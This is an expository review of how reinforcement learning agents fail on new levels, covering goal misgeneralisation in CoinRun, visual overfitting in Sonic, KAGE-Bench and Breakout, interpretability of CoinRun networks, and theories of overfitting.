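The prior probabilities $\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)$ and $\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$ measure how plausible each reward function or rule is before anyone sees the agent play. The agent's failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and, on average over its trajectories, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$. This means its behaviour looks more like pursuing a goal than following a rule without one, but the goal is not the intended one.

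The answer depends on the choice of priors, and the probabilities can be impractical to calculate. One way to obtain $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ would be to train an agent for every possible reward function. Langosco and colleagues calculated the two sums only for a small grid world, and for the Procgen games they inferred a plausible goal from the agents' behaviour. In CoinRun they considered two possible goals, moving right and moving towards a tall, left-facing wall, and further experiments supported moving right.

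They also found that the CoinRun agent's policy and value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, a direction for the policy and a location for the value function. A value estimate that rises near a place therefore doesn't show that reaching that place is the policy's goal.

Langosco and colleagues consider this failure potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill. An agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach much worse situations. The CoinRun experiment shows only that an agent can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal.

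### Other substitutes for the intended goal

The same researchers produced similar failures with other cues. In Procgen's Maze, they always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The agent's substitute for the intended goal was a place, rather than a direction as in the coin experiment.

In another maze experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. It then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched the line's colour but not its shape, in 89% of 102 trials. This count excludes trials in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, since the training levels were equally consistent with "find the line" and "find the yellow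 thing".

The moved coin involves the same ambiguity. The reward function specifies the coin, but the agent sees only the rewards, which fit both reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall. A human player would probably guess that the coin matters, since coins matter in many other games. An agent that has only played CoinRun has no such reason to prefer the coin to the wall.

An agent can learn a substitute goal even if it doesn't fit the reward perfectly. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was useful to pick up every key. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless and collecting them delayed its rewards.

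Langosco and colleagues identify two necessary conditions for such failures. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, and some substitute goal must correlate with reward in training but not in the test. Even when both conditions hold, the agent might still learn the intended goal. The researchers expect it to learn the substitute when the substitute is easier to learn, either because the network can detect it more readily or because it gives more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, for example, "move right" applies at every step of a level, whereas the coin matters only once it comes into view.

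### How much variety corrects the goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. These agents had already encountered coins in unusual places during training, so their test was not zero-shot, unlike the one with the moved coin.

The effect is surprisingly large given how little reward was at stake. Judging by the baseline in *CoinRun*, an agent that ignored the coin would still run into it by accident in roughly half of the altered levels, so always running right would reduce its training return by only about 1%. That loss was apparently enough to teach agents to go for the coin.

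Training levels don't have to include every coin position that will appear in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the moved-coin experiment and found the same failure when the coin was in the middle of the level. But agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level could collect coins anywhere, including parts of the level where they had never seen one.

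Agents in the cheese maze needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and made that region larger for each successive agent. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the corner was still a good guide to the cheese, though no longer a perfect one, and agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

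## Experiments that change only the appearance

Researchers can change a game's graphics while leaving its layout, rules and rewards alone, as HackAtari does when it recolours objects. Moving the coin in CoinRun, by contrast, changes what the agent must do to earn the reward. If the altered image still shows everything a player needs to know, changing only the graphics isolates how the network processes the image, which testing on held-out Procgen levels does not.

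### Cues that track progress

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the 47 training levels of the Sonic benchmark until they scored 5,000 points. They computed saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and score, along with clouds and other background textures. None of these matters to what Sonic should do next, but they all change as he moves through a level. For example, the timer counts up and the background slides backwards as he runs forwards. Song and colleagues use the term observational overfitting for this dependence on image features that don't affect how the game works.

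One experiment tested how much an agent could learn from the timer and score alone. The agents couldn't see Sonic, the enemies or the ground, but they still reached 5,000 points on the training levels. Presumably they learned which buttons to press at which moment.

The researchers also covered the timer and score with a black rectangle during training. The average score on the 11 unseen levels then rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are probably real, but they are only about 10%. The agents could still use the background to track their progress, and covering the timer did not prepare them for new layouts.

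Because Sonic levels differ in layout as well as appearance, Song and colleagues also constructed a family of tasks that differ only in what the agent sees. Every task has the same true state $s$, such as the positions of the objects, and the agent receives the observation

$$o = h(f(s),\, g_\theta(s))$$

The function $f$ produces the features that look the same in every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function $g_\theta$ produces the irrelevant features, such as the background, which depend on the level's label $\theta$. The function $h$ joins the two into one observation. Within a single level, the irrelevant features can reveal as much about the state as the relevant ones, but they encode it differently in the next level.

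Earlier tests also put changing backgrounds behind games, including natural video behind Atari games. A video moves independently of the game, so it tests whether an agent can cope with a distraction. In Song and colleagues' construction, the background moves with the game, so the agent can use it in place of the features that matter.

The simplest version is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the best action is a fixed matrix $P$ multiplied by the state. The observation contains 100 relevant numbers and 1,000 irrelevant ones, and each set is enough to recover the state. Suppose an agent trains on one level, $\theta$, and relies on the relevant features for a share $\alpha$ of its action and on the irrelevant ones for the rest. On level $\theta'$, its action is

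$$a = \alpha P s + (1-\alpha)\, P\, W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'}\, s$$

where $W_\theta$ is the random matrix that generates the irrelevant features of level $\theta$. On the training level, $W_\theta^\top W_\theta$ is the identity matrix, so the action is $Ps$ for every value of $\alpha$. The agent plays perfectly whichever features it relies on, and its training return can't reveal which ones those are. On any other level the second term is wrong, and only an agent with $\alpha = 1$ still plays perfectly.

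Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of this problem, gradient descent can't remove the irrelevant part, so a gap always remains. In experiments on the full problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant features. Adding linear layers to the policy or widening them shrank the gap, although neither change let the policy represent any new functions. They report a similar effect for neural networks on standard control tasks.

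These results show that irrelevant features can cause a generalisation gap even when every level has the same rules and layout. However, the construction always puts the relevant and irrelevant features in separate, fixed places. This is true of Sonic's timer, but in most games the background surrounds the objects that matter and moves around the screen.

### One visual factor at a time

In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game specifically to test how changes in appearance affect agents. The character has 500 steps to run as far right as possible over uneven ground. The agent sees a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and chooses a combination of left, right and jump. It earns reward for covering new ground and loses some for jumping, standing still and each step that passes. Separate settings control the background, the character, other moving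 figures, lighting, image filters and platform colour.

The researchers also set out formally why a drop in score must come from the image. Let $\xi$ be the visual settings, and $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ the probability that the game displays image $o$ in situation $s$. If a policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ has no memory, the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s)$$

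Changing the graphics therefore affects play in the same way as keeping the graphics and switching to a different policy. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The difference in score between two visual settings is exactly the difference in score between two policies playing the same game.

The benchmark consists of 34 pairs of training and test settings. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO with a convolutional network ten times for 25 million steps. They tested the agents at intervals under both settings, with no practice on the test setting. A perfect run covers a distance of about 500, and an episode counts as a success if the character covers at least 490. These are the averages for each type of change:

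| What changes | Pairs | Success, training setting (%) | Success, test setting (%) | Loss of distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters | 9 | 83 | 11 | 11.7 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82 | 16 | 20.8 |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 86 | 32 | 4.0 |
| Background | 10 | 90 | 42 | 30.5 |
| Moving distractors | 6 | 81 | 56 | 4.0 |
| Character's appearance | 5 | 76 | 60 | 2.4 |

Filters reduced the success rate the most. Removing all colour lowered it from 100% to 2%, and shifting every hue by 180 degrees lowered it from 86% to 1%. The filter that made the image coarser had the smallest effect, lowering the rate from 67% to 44%.

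The average for backgrounds hides a sharp contrast between agents that trained on plain black and agents that trained on pictures:

| Training background | Test background | Success, training (%) | Success, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Random noise | 90 | 1 |
| Black | Purple | 90 | 7 |
| Black | 128 pictures | 90 | 6 |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 80 | 65 |
| One picture | Another picture | 94 | 85 |
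| Three pictures | Another picture | 77 | 78 |

Agents trained only on a black background failed even on a plain purple one. Agents trained with a single picture as the background did well with a different picture, and with three training pictures the gap between training and new backgrounds disappeared. The agents trained on black may have failed because almost anything bright on a black background is part of the level, so the network never has to learn to tell objects from the background.

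Some changes made little or no difference. Adding 27 kinds of figures to the scenery left success at 80%, and changing the character from a teal circle to a pink one reduced it only from 99% to 85%. But when Cherepanov and colleagues added seven moving shapes identical to the character, success fell from 75% to 6%. The image may be at fault rather than the network, because anyone shown a single still image of eight identical circles would struggle to tell which one they control. The mathematical argument shows that the loss comes from the image, but not that the image still contains enough information to play well. Extreme brightness or contrast may also erase details that the agent needs. The study has no human players for comparison, so its results can't distinguish unreadable images from readable ones that the network processes incorrectly.

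The agents also played better than the success rate suggests. Without colour, they still covered an average distance of 436, compared with 499 in the normal game, but they almost never reached 490. The character moves about one unit per step, so an agent that loses more than about ten steps in an episode fails.

A policy that always presses right and jump, without looking at the screen, succeeds 59% of the time. The trained agents succeed about as often when the character's appearance changes, and far less often under most filters. However, the fixed policy loses so much reward by constantly jumping that its return is about −5,000, while the trained agents averaged −409 with a changed character. Neither success rate nor return is a sufficient measure of skill in this game.

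The ranking of these changes is specific to the benchmark. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the 34 pairs after a pilot study of which changes affected this PPO agent, and they warn against treating the ranking as universal. The figure for platform colour comes from one pair. For each run, they report the best result at any point in training, chosen separately for each setting. This makes transfer look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because nobody can choose the best version of an agent for a setting they haven't seen.

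These experiments also don't show how much of the gap on new levels is due to appearance. Appearance can't explain the whole gap, because Zhang and colleagues' agents overfitted to mazes without having to interpret a picture. The benchmark also has only one game and no changes of perspective. But the weakness isn't limited to simple platform games or to PPO. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents that plan ahead with a learned model also do worse in simulated robot tasks when the background, lighting or camera position changes. In such agents, an error in interpreting the image carries over into each later step of the plan.

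### Recoloured bricks in Breakout

Changing part of the image should do little harm if the policy doesn't depend on that part. Beylier, Selder and colleagues tested this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break rows of bricks. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: PPO, A2C, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average.

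The researchers measured each agent's "attention" with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the network's output to the pixels, dividing the credit for the output at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. The researchers added up the credit for the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score. They repeated the measurement on the same 50 images throughout training, so any change in the result came from the network.

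Early in training, DQN, QR-DQN, PPO and A2C agents all shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. The bricks eventually received about 60% of the attention in DQN and QR-DQN agents, but only about 20% in PPO and A2C agents.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in average score $r$:

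$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\mathrm{changed}} - r_{\mathrm{normal}}}{r_{\mathrm{normal}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the change made no difference, and −1 means that the agent scored nothing. During training, the values for DQN and QR-DQN agents approached −1, while those for PPO and A2C agents stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and a wall, which together cover about as many pixels as the bricks. This had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms, so the number of changed pixels alone does not explain the failures. QR-DQN scored about 400 points on the normal game, the same as PPO and A2C, so the problem was not visible in its ordinary scores.

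The algorithms also differed in learning rate and other settings, so this comparison can't show why some of them depended on the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN learn repeatedly from stored play, which could make particular arrangements of bricks more influential. Beylier and colleagues got better evidence by varying the amount of stored play from 100 to 1 million steps. With more stored play, attention to the bricks rose from roughly 25% to 60%, and DQN agents with less stored play coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each condition had only three agents.

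Relying on the bricks is less clearly a mistake than relying on Sonic's timer, because the bricks are part of the task and determine how many points remain available. The mistake was to rely on their exact appearance. Standard Atari processing turns the image grey, so the new colour would have changed only the brightness of the bricks in the agents' input.

DQN's near-total failure seems to conflict with a test by Farebrother and colleagues, in which DQN kept more than half of its score on Breakout with invisible bricks. But their agents were much weaker, averaging 72.5 points on the normal game, compared with about 200 for Beylier and colleagues' DQN agents. DQN's attention to the bricks increased as training continued, so stronger agents may depend on them more. The two studies also differed in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

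The attention measurements would be weak evidence without the recolouring test. Saliency methods can disagree, and their results can depend on an object's size or edges as well as on what the network has learned. Beylier and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with three other methods and found the same pattern. They also cite earlier work that found researchers had experimentally tested only 7% of claims based on saliency maps.

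### Inside a network trained on CoinRun

Changing a game's graphics can show that a network depends on a feature, but not how the network detects it. *Understanding RL Vision* examines the network's internals instead. Hilton and colleagues trained a network on freshly generated CoinRun levels for about 2 billion steps, until it failed only about 1 level in 200. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found groups of features that responded to recognisable objects, including coins, saws and enemies moving left. Generally, coins raised the network's estimate of its chance of success, and saws and enemies lowered it.

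The network sometimes misidentified objects. In one image, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the agent's own character, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, looked like a saw. Each error lasted a single step and didn't affect the agent's behaviour. Other failures occurred because the network has no memory. In one level, an enemy moved in front of a saw while the character was in mid-air, and the network couldn't take the hidden saw into account.

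To check that they had identified the features correctly, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. Each object corresponds to a direction $v$ in the layer's activations, and multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. They built this step into the weights of the next layer, then tested each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by what the character hit:

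| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw direction made the agent run into saws without affecting how it dealt with enemies. Making the saws invisible caused far more failures, though, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

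The researchers found such features only in networks trained on many levels. Averaged over both agents and both judges, the share of features that made sense stayed between 13% and 20% for agents trained on 100 to 1,000 levels. It was 35% at 3,000 levels, 68% at 10,000 and about 84% at 30,000 or more. The judgements were subjective, but the trend resembles the agents' improvement on new levels over the same range.

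Hilton and colleagues propose that readable features tend to appear where the training levels vary enough, and only there. CoinRun's generator rearranges objects but draws them from a small set of pictures. This fits their finding that the layer that detects objects was the easiest to understand. Earlier layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour patterns, and later ones responded to combinations that were hard to interpret. Hilton and colleagues consider the idea highly unproven, partly because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

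If they are right, an agent can solve nearly every held-out level and still recognise objects by small pixel patterns that new artwork would disrupt. They tried to encourage better vision by retraining the network with generated artwork and by adding noise to the images. Neither change made the network's features noticeably easier to visualise, and they suspect that simple pixel patterns were still enough to play the game. More varied artwork may therefore help only if it makes such patterns unreliable.

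## Theories of why agents overfit

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why agents do worse on new levels. The simplest treats levels like the examples in supervised learning, where a model trained on too few examples makes more mistakes on new ones. Other explanations depend on features of reinforcement learning itself: agents get no practice acting under uncertainty, learning a value function encourages a network to recognise individual levels, and the training data keep changing as the agent improves. These explanations can all be true at once, but they imply different remedies besides training on more levels.

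### Too few levels

If a policy is chosen without looking at the training levels, its average return on them may be higher or lower than its average on all levels, but these errors cancel out over many possible training sets. With training, the errors no longer cancel out, because training selects a policy that does well on those particular levels. Part of the training score then comes from details that other levels don't share.

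Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on the size of the resulting gap. Suppose an agent trains on a set $I$ of $n$ independently drawn levels, and all expected returns lie within a range of width $C$. If $V^I_\pi$ is the policy's expected return on the training levels and $V_\pi$ its expected return on all levels, then

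$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_I\left[V^I_\pi - V_\pi\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{n}\,\mathrm{MI}(I,\pi)}$$

The mutual information $\mathrm{MI}(I,\pi)$ measures how much the trained policy reveals about which levels were in the training set. It is zero if training would have produced the same policy on any set of levels, and then there is no gap on average. (The published version puts the absolute value inside the average. That is slightly too strong, because even a policy chosen in advance will score a little differently on any finite set of levels.)

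The bound is very loose. Bertran and colleagues trained an agent on 500 CoinRun levels with little regularisation, and it averaged 9.74 points out of 10 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones, a gap of 2.27. With $n = 500$ and $C = 10$, the bound is $0.63\sqrt{\mathrm{MI}}$. If the network retained one bit of information about each level, the mutual information would be 500 bits, or 347 in the natural units that the formula uses, and the bound would be 11.8 points, which is more than the largest possible gap of 10. The bound would match the measured gap only if the policy revealed about 19 bits about all 500 levels together. Measuring the true mutual information is impractical for a deep network, because it depends on the policies that training would have produced on other sets of levels.

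The formula is more useful for showing when extra levels should help. If an agent stores a fixed amount of information about each level, the mutual information grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound stays the same. The bound shrinks only if the agent stores less about each level as levels are added. This may be why CoinRun gaps narrowed slowly at first. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, Nature-CNN's gap fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas $1/\sqrt{n}$ alone would give a factor of 3.2.

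The sampling explanation also predicts that more varied tasks need more training levels. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) tested this mostly on simple control tasks, where the seed sets the starting position or the target. About 10 training seeds were enough for Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and about 5 for a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box. When there were five boxes and the agent received a number indicating the right one, agents still overfitted with 100 seeds. Agents that balanced a pole on a cart also overfitted when they received pixels, but not when they received the positions and speeds as four numbers.

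In another of their tasks, an agent uncovered parts of a hidden picture of a handwritten digit until it could name the digit. After training on 10,000 pictures, it still did worse on new pictures than on the training ones, and the gap was larger than that of a network that saw each picture whole. The researchers attribute the difference to the many partial views that a single picture can produce. The number of levels therefore doesn't fully measure how well a training set covers the situations an agent will meet.

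### What an agent gains by recognising levels

Training rewards an agent for recognising its levels, because the agent plays a level better when it knows the level in advance. Bertran and colleagues describe each training level as deterministic, meaning that the same sequence of actions always gives the same result. An agent can then memorise events that are unpredictable in the game as a whole.

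A slot machine with many levers shows how large the benefit can be. If one lever pays out more often than the others, the best general policy is always to pull that one. But if a training level fixes in advance which pulls will pay, an agent can memorise a winning lever for each turn and win almost every time. On a machine with fresh random outcomes, the memorised sequence does little better than always pulling a bad lever. More generally, the best policy that identifies the level does at least as well on the training levels as the best policy that considers only the current situation, but on the full set of levels it does no better and may do much worse.

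Bertran and colleagues compare memorised play in CoinRun to speed-running, in which people race through a video game they know by heart. An agent can take a running jump without checking the landing place if it has memorised that nothing dangerous is there. To look for this behaviour, they compared an agent trained on 500 levels with one trained on unlimited levels. The agent with unlimited levels scored lower on those 500 levels (9.14 against 9.74) but higher on new ones (9.05 against 7.47). When it reached the coin on the 500 levels, it also took an average of 4.65 frames longer, in episodes of about 45 to 50 frames. On new levels, the difference was only 1.51 frames.

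This fits the idea that the agent trained on 500 levels had learned to rush through them, although the evidence is indirect. The time difference varied a lot between levels, with standard deviations of 8.39 frames on the training levels and 12.49 on new ones.

An agent may still be able to recognise a training level from its layout when irrelevant screen cues, such as the background, are hidden. For example, only one training level may have two enemies before the first platform. An agent with memory needs to remember some of what it has seen to play well, and it can use the same information to work out which level it is in.

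### What to do when unsure

Some agents do worse than random play, which memorising levels doesn't by itself explain. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose every level of a game has two identical doors, one leading to the goal and the other back to the start. A pattern on the wall encodes which door is correct, but the agent has seen too few levels to learn the code. It also has no memory, so it can't tell whether it has already tried a door.

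On a new level, a policy that always chooses the left door succeeds half the time. If the left door is wrong, the agent returns to the start, sees the same image and chooses left again until time runs out. A policy that chooses at random will eventually pick the correct door. The probability that it does so within five tries is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{31}{32} \approx 97\%$$

Training on known levels never teaches an agent to choose at random, although random choice can score better on new levels. Suppose each level has two doors, and the agent can memorise the correct one for each wall pattern. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, minus 10% for each failed try, with five tries allowed. On the training levels, an agent that has memorised the doors averages 1 point, and one that chooses at random averages 0.89. On new levels, random choice still averages 0.89, but an agent that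 picks the same door on every try averages only 0.5. The training objective includes only the scores on training levels, so further practice makes the policy more certain about familiar patterns but doesn't reward it for being less certain about unfamiliar ones.

With an unlimited supply of levels, the agent could not memorise which door was correct in each one. If it still couldn't read the code, it would be unsure during training too, and choosing at random would earn more reward than always choosing the same door.

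*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* develops a theory of this kind of uncertainty. The wall pattern determines the correct door, so in principle the game is fully observed, meaning the image contains everything needed to choose the best action. But an agent that can't read the pattern is as uncertain about the door as one that can't see it. The paper therefore treats a new level as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for problems where part of the situation is hidden.

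Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the agent's experience on its training levels. Many possible games $\mathcal{M}$ fit this experience but differ on the levels that the agent hasn't seen. Each $\mathcal{M}$ is a complete game with all its levels, and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the probability that it is the true one, given the experience. In what the researchers call the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins by drawing a game from this distribution without revealing it to the agent. A policy's expected return is

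$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is its return in game $\mathcal{M}$. The researchers prove that this equals the expected return at test time, as long as the probabilities assigned before training were right. The best policy for this hidden-game problem is therefore the best policy for new levels.

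Such a policy can be quite different from one produced by ordinary training. It generally needs a memory, because earlier events in an episode are evidence about which game the agent is in. Without a memory, it generally has to choose some actions at random. It may even choose actions that are wrong in every possible game. Suppose games A and B are equally likely. One button earns 1 point in A and loses 2 in B, a second button does the reverse, and a third does nothing. An agent that knew the game would never press the third button. But if the agent doesn't know the game and has no memory, the third button is the best choice, because each of the others loses half a point on average.

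Adding randomness everywhere isn't a general solution. The same paper describes a series of forks with the goal at either the far left or the far right. For an agent without memory, the best policy is to choose at random at the first fork and then keep going the same way. With ten forks, if the agent has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at each fork after the first, it stays on course in only $0.9^9$, or 39%, of its attempts. The agent needs to act randomly only where it is unsure, but a general bonus for randomness, such as the one in PPO, encourages it everywhere.

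### Evidence from guessing games and mazes

To test the idea, the researchers turned image classification into a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. It keeps seeing the same picture until it guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses. The researchers trained DQN on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended.

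Two simple changes improved the agent's results on new pictures without affecting its training performance. One had the agent guess at random after a wrong first answer. The other had it try the categories from most to least likely, as ranked by a classifier trained on the same pictures as the agent. Neither change would matter in ordinary classification, which allows only one guess.

The theory also gives the right amount of randomness for this game. An agent without memory should choose each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. If one category has an 80% chance and another has 20%, the agent should choose the likelier one two thirds of the time. It then makes 0.8 wrong guesses per picture on average. Always choosing the likelier category would average 4 wrong guesses, because the agent would use up all 20 guesses on one picture in five.

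The two-door example may also explain why PPO agents trained on only a few Procgen mazes did worse than random play on new ones. With 50 training mazes, their return on new mazes fell as training went on. This would happen if the agents became more certain of their choices without choosing better, but the researchers didn't establish that repeated wrong turns caused the decline.

Keshari found that greedy play failed on new Miner levels, but it also did badly on the training levels, averaging about 1.2 points against 7.5 with sampling. The failure on new levels is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, since not knowing the level can't be its main cause.

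### How the value function can identify levels

Choosing an action and predicting the remaining reward can require different information. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. The character, bombs and platform start in the same places in both levels, but one background is black and the other is blue. The correct action in both is to move right, but a PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one.

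Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so the discounted values of the two starting positions are $10\gamma^{24}$ and $10\gamma^{50}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they are 7.9 and 6.1. Nothing relevant on screen shows how long the level is. If the network predicted the same value for both images, its best prediction would be about 7.0, which is off by about 0.9 for each level. It can reduce this error by using any difference between the images, such as the colour of the background.

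PPO's policy and value function usually share a network, so training to reduce the value function's error also changes the features the policy uses. Training may lead the network to distinguish levels by their backgrounds, and the policy can start to depend on those backgrounds even though the right action does not depend on them.

The strength of this effect should depend on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the two values are 9.8 and 9.5, so the network gains much less by telling the levels apart. The effect should also be weaker when levels have similar lengths or when the whole level is visible, because the network could then predict the value from relevant features. Raileanu and Fergus likewise expect their method to help most in partially visible games with a goal to reach and levels of varying length.

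In one experiment, the value predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels of Ninja rose almost in a straight line during an episode as the agent approached the goal. The values predicted by an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow a straight line. This suggests that the first agent had memorised how many steps remained, much as Hilton and colleagues found in CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels.

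Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on six training sets of between 200 and 10,000 levels. In Plunder and Maze, agents trained on more levels had larger errors in their value functions and higher scores on new levels. This correlation fits the theory but only weakly supports it, because adding levels both makes values harder to memorise and improves play on new levels. Value errors and scores would therefore rise together even if the value function had no effect on the policy.

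A better test is to change what the policy network learns to predict. In four Procgen games, agents did better on new levels when the policy network learned to predict the advantage instead of the value. Giving the value function its own network was not enough if the policy network still had to predict the value. But the agents that predicted the advantage also scored higher on their training levels, so part of the improvement may come from learning the game more effectively. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

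The value function can't be the only cause of overfitting. In the grid mazes of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, the input contained the whole maze, so an agent could in principle have worked out the remaining reward without recognising the level. Agents trained on ten mazes still failed on new ones.

### Lasting effects of early training

In ordinary supervised learning, the training examples and their correct answers stay the same throughout. An agent's training data change even if the game doesn't. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify three reasons. A better policy gets further into the game and encounters new situations. It also earns more from the situations it already knew, so their true values rise. And the network learns partly from its own predictions. Its target for the value of situation $s$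 is typically

$$r + \gamma V_\phi(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\phi$ the network's current weights. Each update changes $\phi$ and therefore changes later targets, even if the policy stays the same. Learning from one's own estimates in this way is called bootstrapping.

Igl and colleagues suspected that data from early in training leave lasting traces in the network. Changing an agent's data also changes how it explores, so they first tested the idea on image classifiers, which they trained for 2,500 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. For the first 1,000 passes, they altered the data in one of three ways. Some networks started with a small share of the photographs and gradually received the rest. Others started with wrong labels that the researchers gradually corrected, and the remaining wrong labels either stayed the same or were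 redrawn at each pass. All the networks trained on the full, correct data for the last 1,500 passes.

Final accuracy on the training photographs was almost unaffected, but accuracy on new photographs was clearly lower in all three cases and did not recover with further training. The problem was in the network's internal features, not its answers on the training data. A fresh network trained to copy those answers did as well on new photographs as a network that had only ever trained on correct data.

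They propose that a network tends to reuse features it learned earlier if they are good enough, instead of learning better ones. To test this, they varied how much of the early data was correct and measured how useful the resulting features were for the real task. Early features that were almost useless, allowing about 30% accuracy, did little lasting harm. Moderately useful ones, allowing about 60%, led to a marked drop in final accuracy on new photographs. This pattern fits the proposal, which implies that a network would not keep features that don't help. The network is also unlikely to have lost its ability to learn, because then the worst early training should have done the most damage.

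For game-playing agents, the evidence comes from tests of a method that periodically trains a fresh network to imitate the current agent and then replaces the agent with that network. The method raised PPO's average score on new levels across six Procgen games, with five runs per game. In Climber, it raised the score on new levels but not on training levels, as the theory predicts, while in BigFish it raised the score on both.

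Replacing the network might also help for a reason unrelated to changing data. Igl and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on an identical network's outputs became more accurate on new examples even when the data had never changed. The photograph experiments show that changing data can do lasting harm, but not how much of an agent's performance gap on new levels it causes.

### Comparing the explanations

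With unlimited levels, the gap between training and test scores closes whichever explanation is right, because an agent that almost never plays the same level twice is effectively scored on new levels throughout training. The shrinking gaps in CoinRun and Procgen therefore can't show which explanation is correct. The explanations differ more in the scores they predict and in what should improve generalisation when the number of levels stays the same.

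| Explanation | Are more levels enough? | Failures beyond ordinary supervised learning | What should help without more levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few levels | Yes, for levels from the same generator | None | Making the policy depend less on individual levels |
| Uncertainty on new levels | Yes, if the agent learns to read new levels or practises being unsure | Repeating a failed action and scoring below random play | Memory, or randomness where the agent is unsure |
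| Value function | Largely, because individual levels become harder to memorise | A policy that depends on level identity because the value function does | Keeping value errors out of the policy's features |
| Changing training data | Not entirely, because early experience is still limited | Lasting harm from early training | Training a fresh network on later data |

Scores below random play are the clearest sign that levels differ from the examples in supervised learning. A classifier that can't tell which of two answers is correct still gets about half of them right, the same as random guessing. In the two-door game, an agent with the same accuracy solves 50% of new levels if it repeats its choices, while random play solves 97%. The sampling explanation accounts for why the agent misjudges the door, and the epistemic POMDP accounts for why repeating that mistake makes it do worse than random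 play.

Memory alone may not solve this problem. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with memory in RandomMazes, and the agents still overfitted. An agent that has memorised its training mazes can solve them without learning how to search an unfamiliar one. Poor exploration may also contribute, because an agent that rarely leaves its usual route gets little practice in recovering from mistakes.

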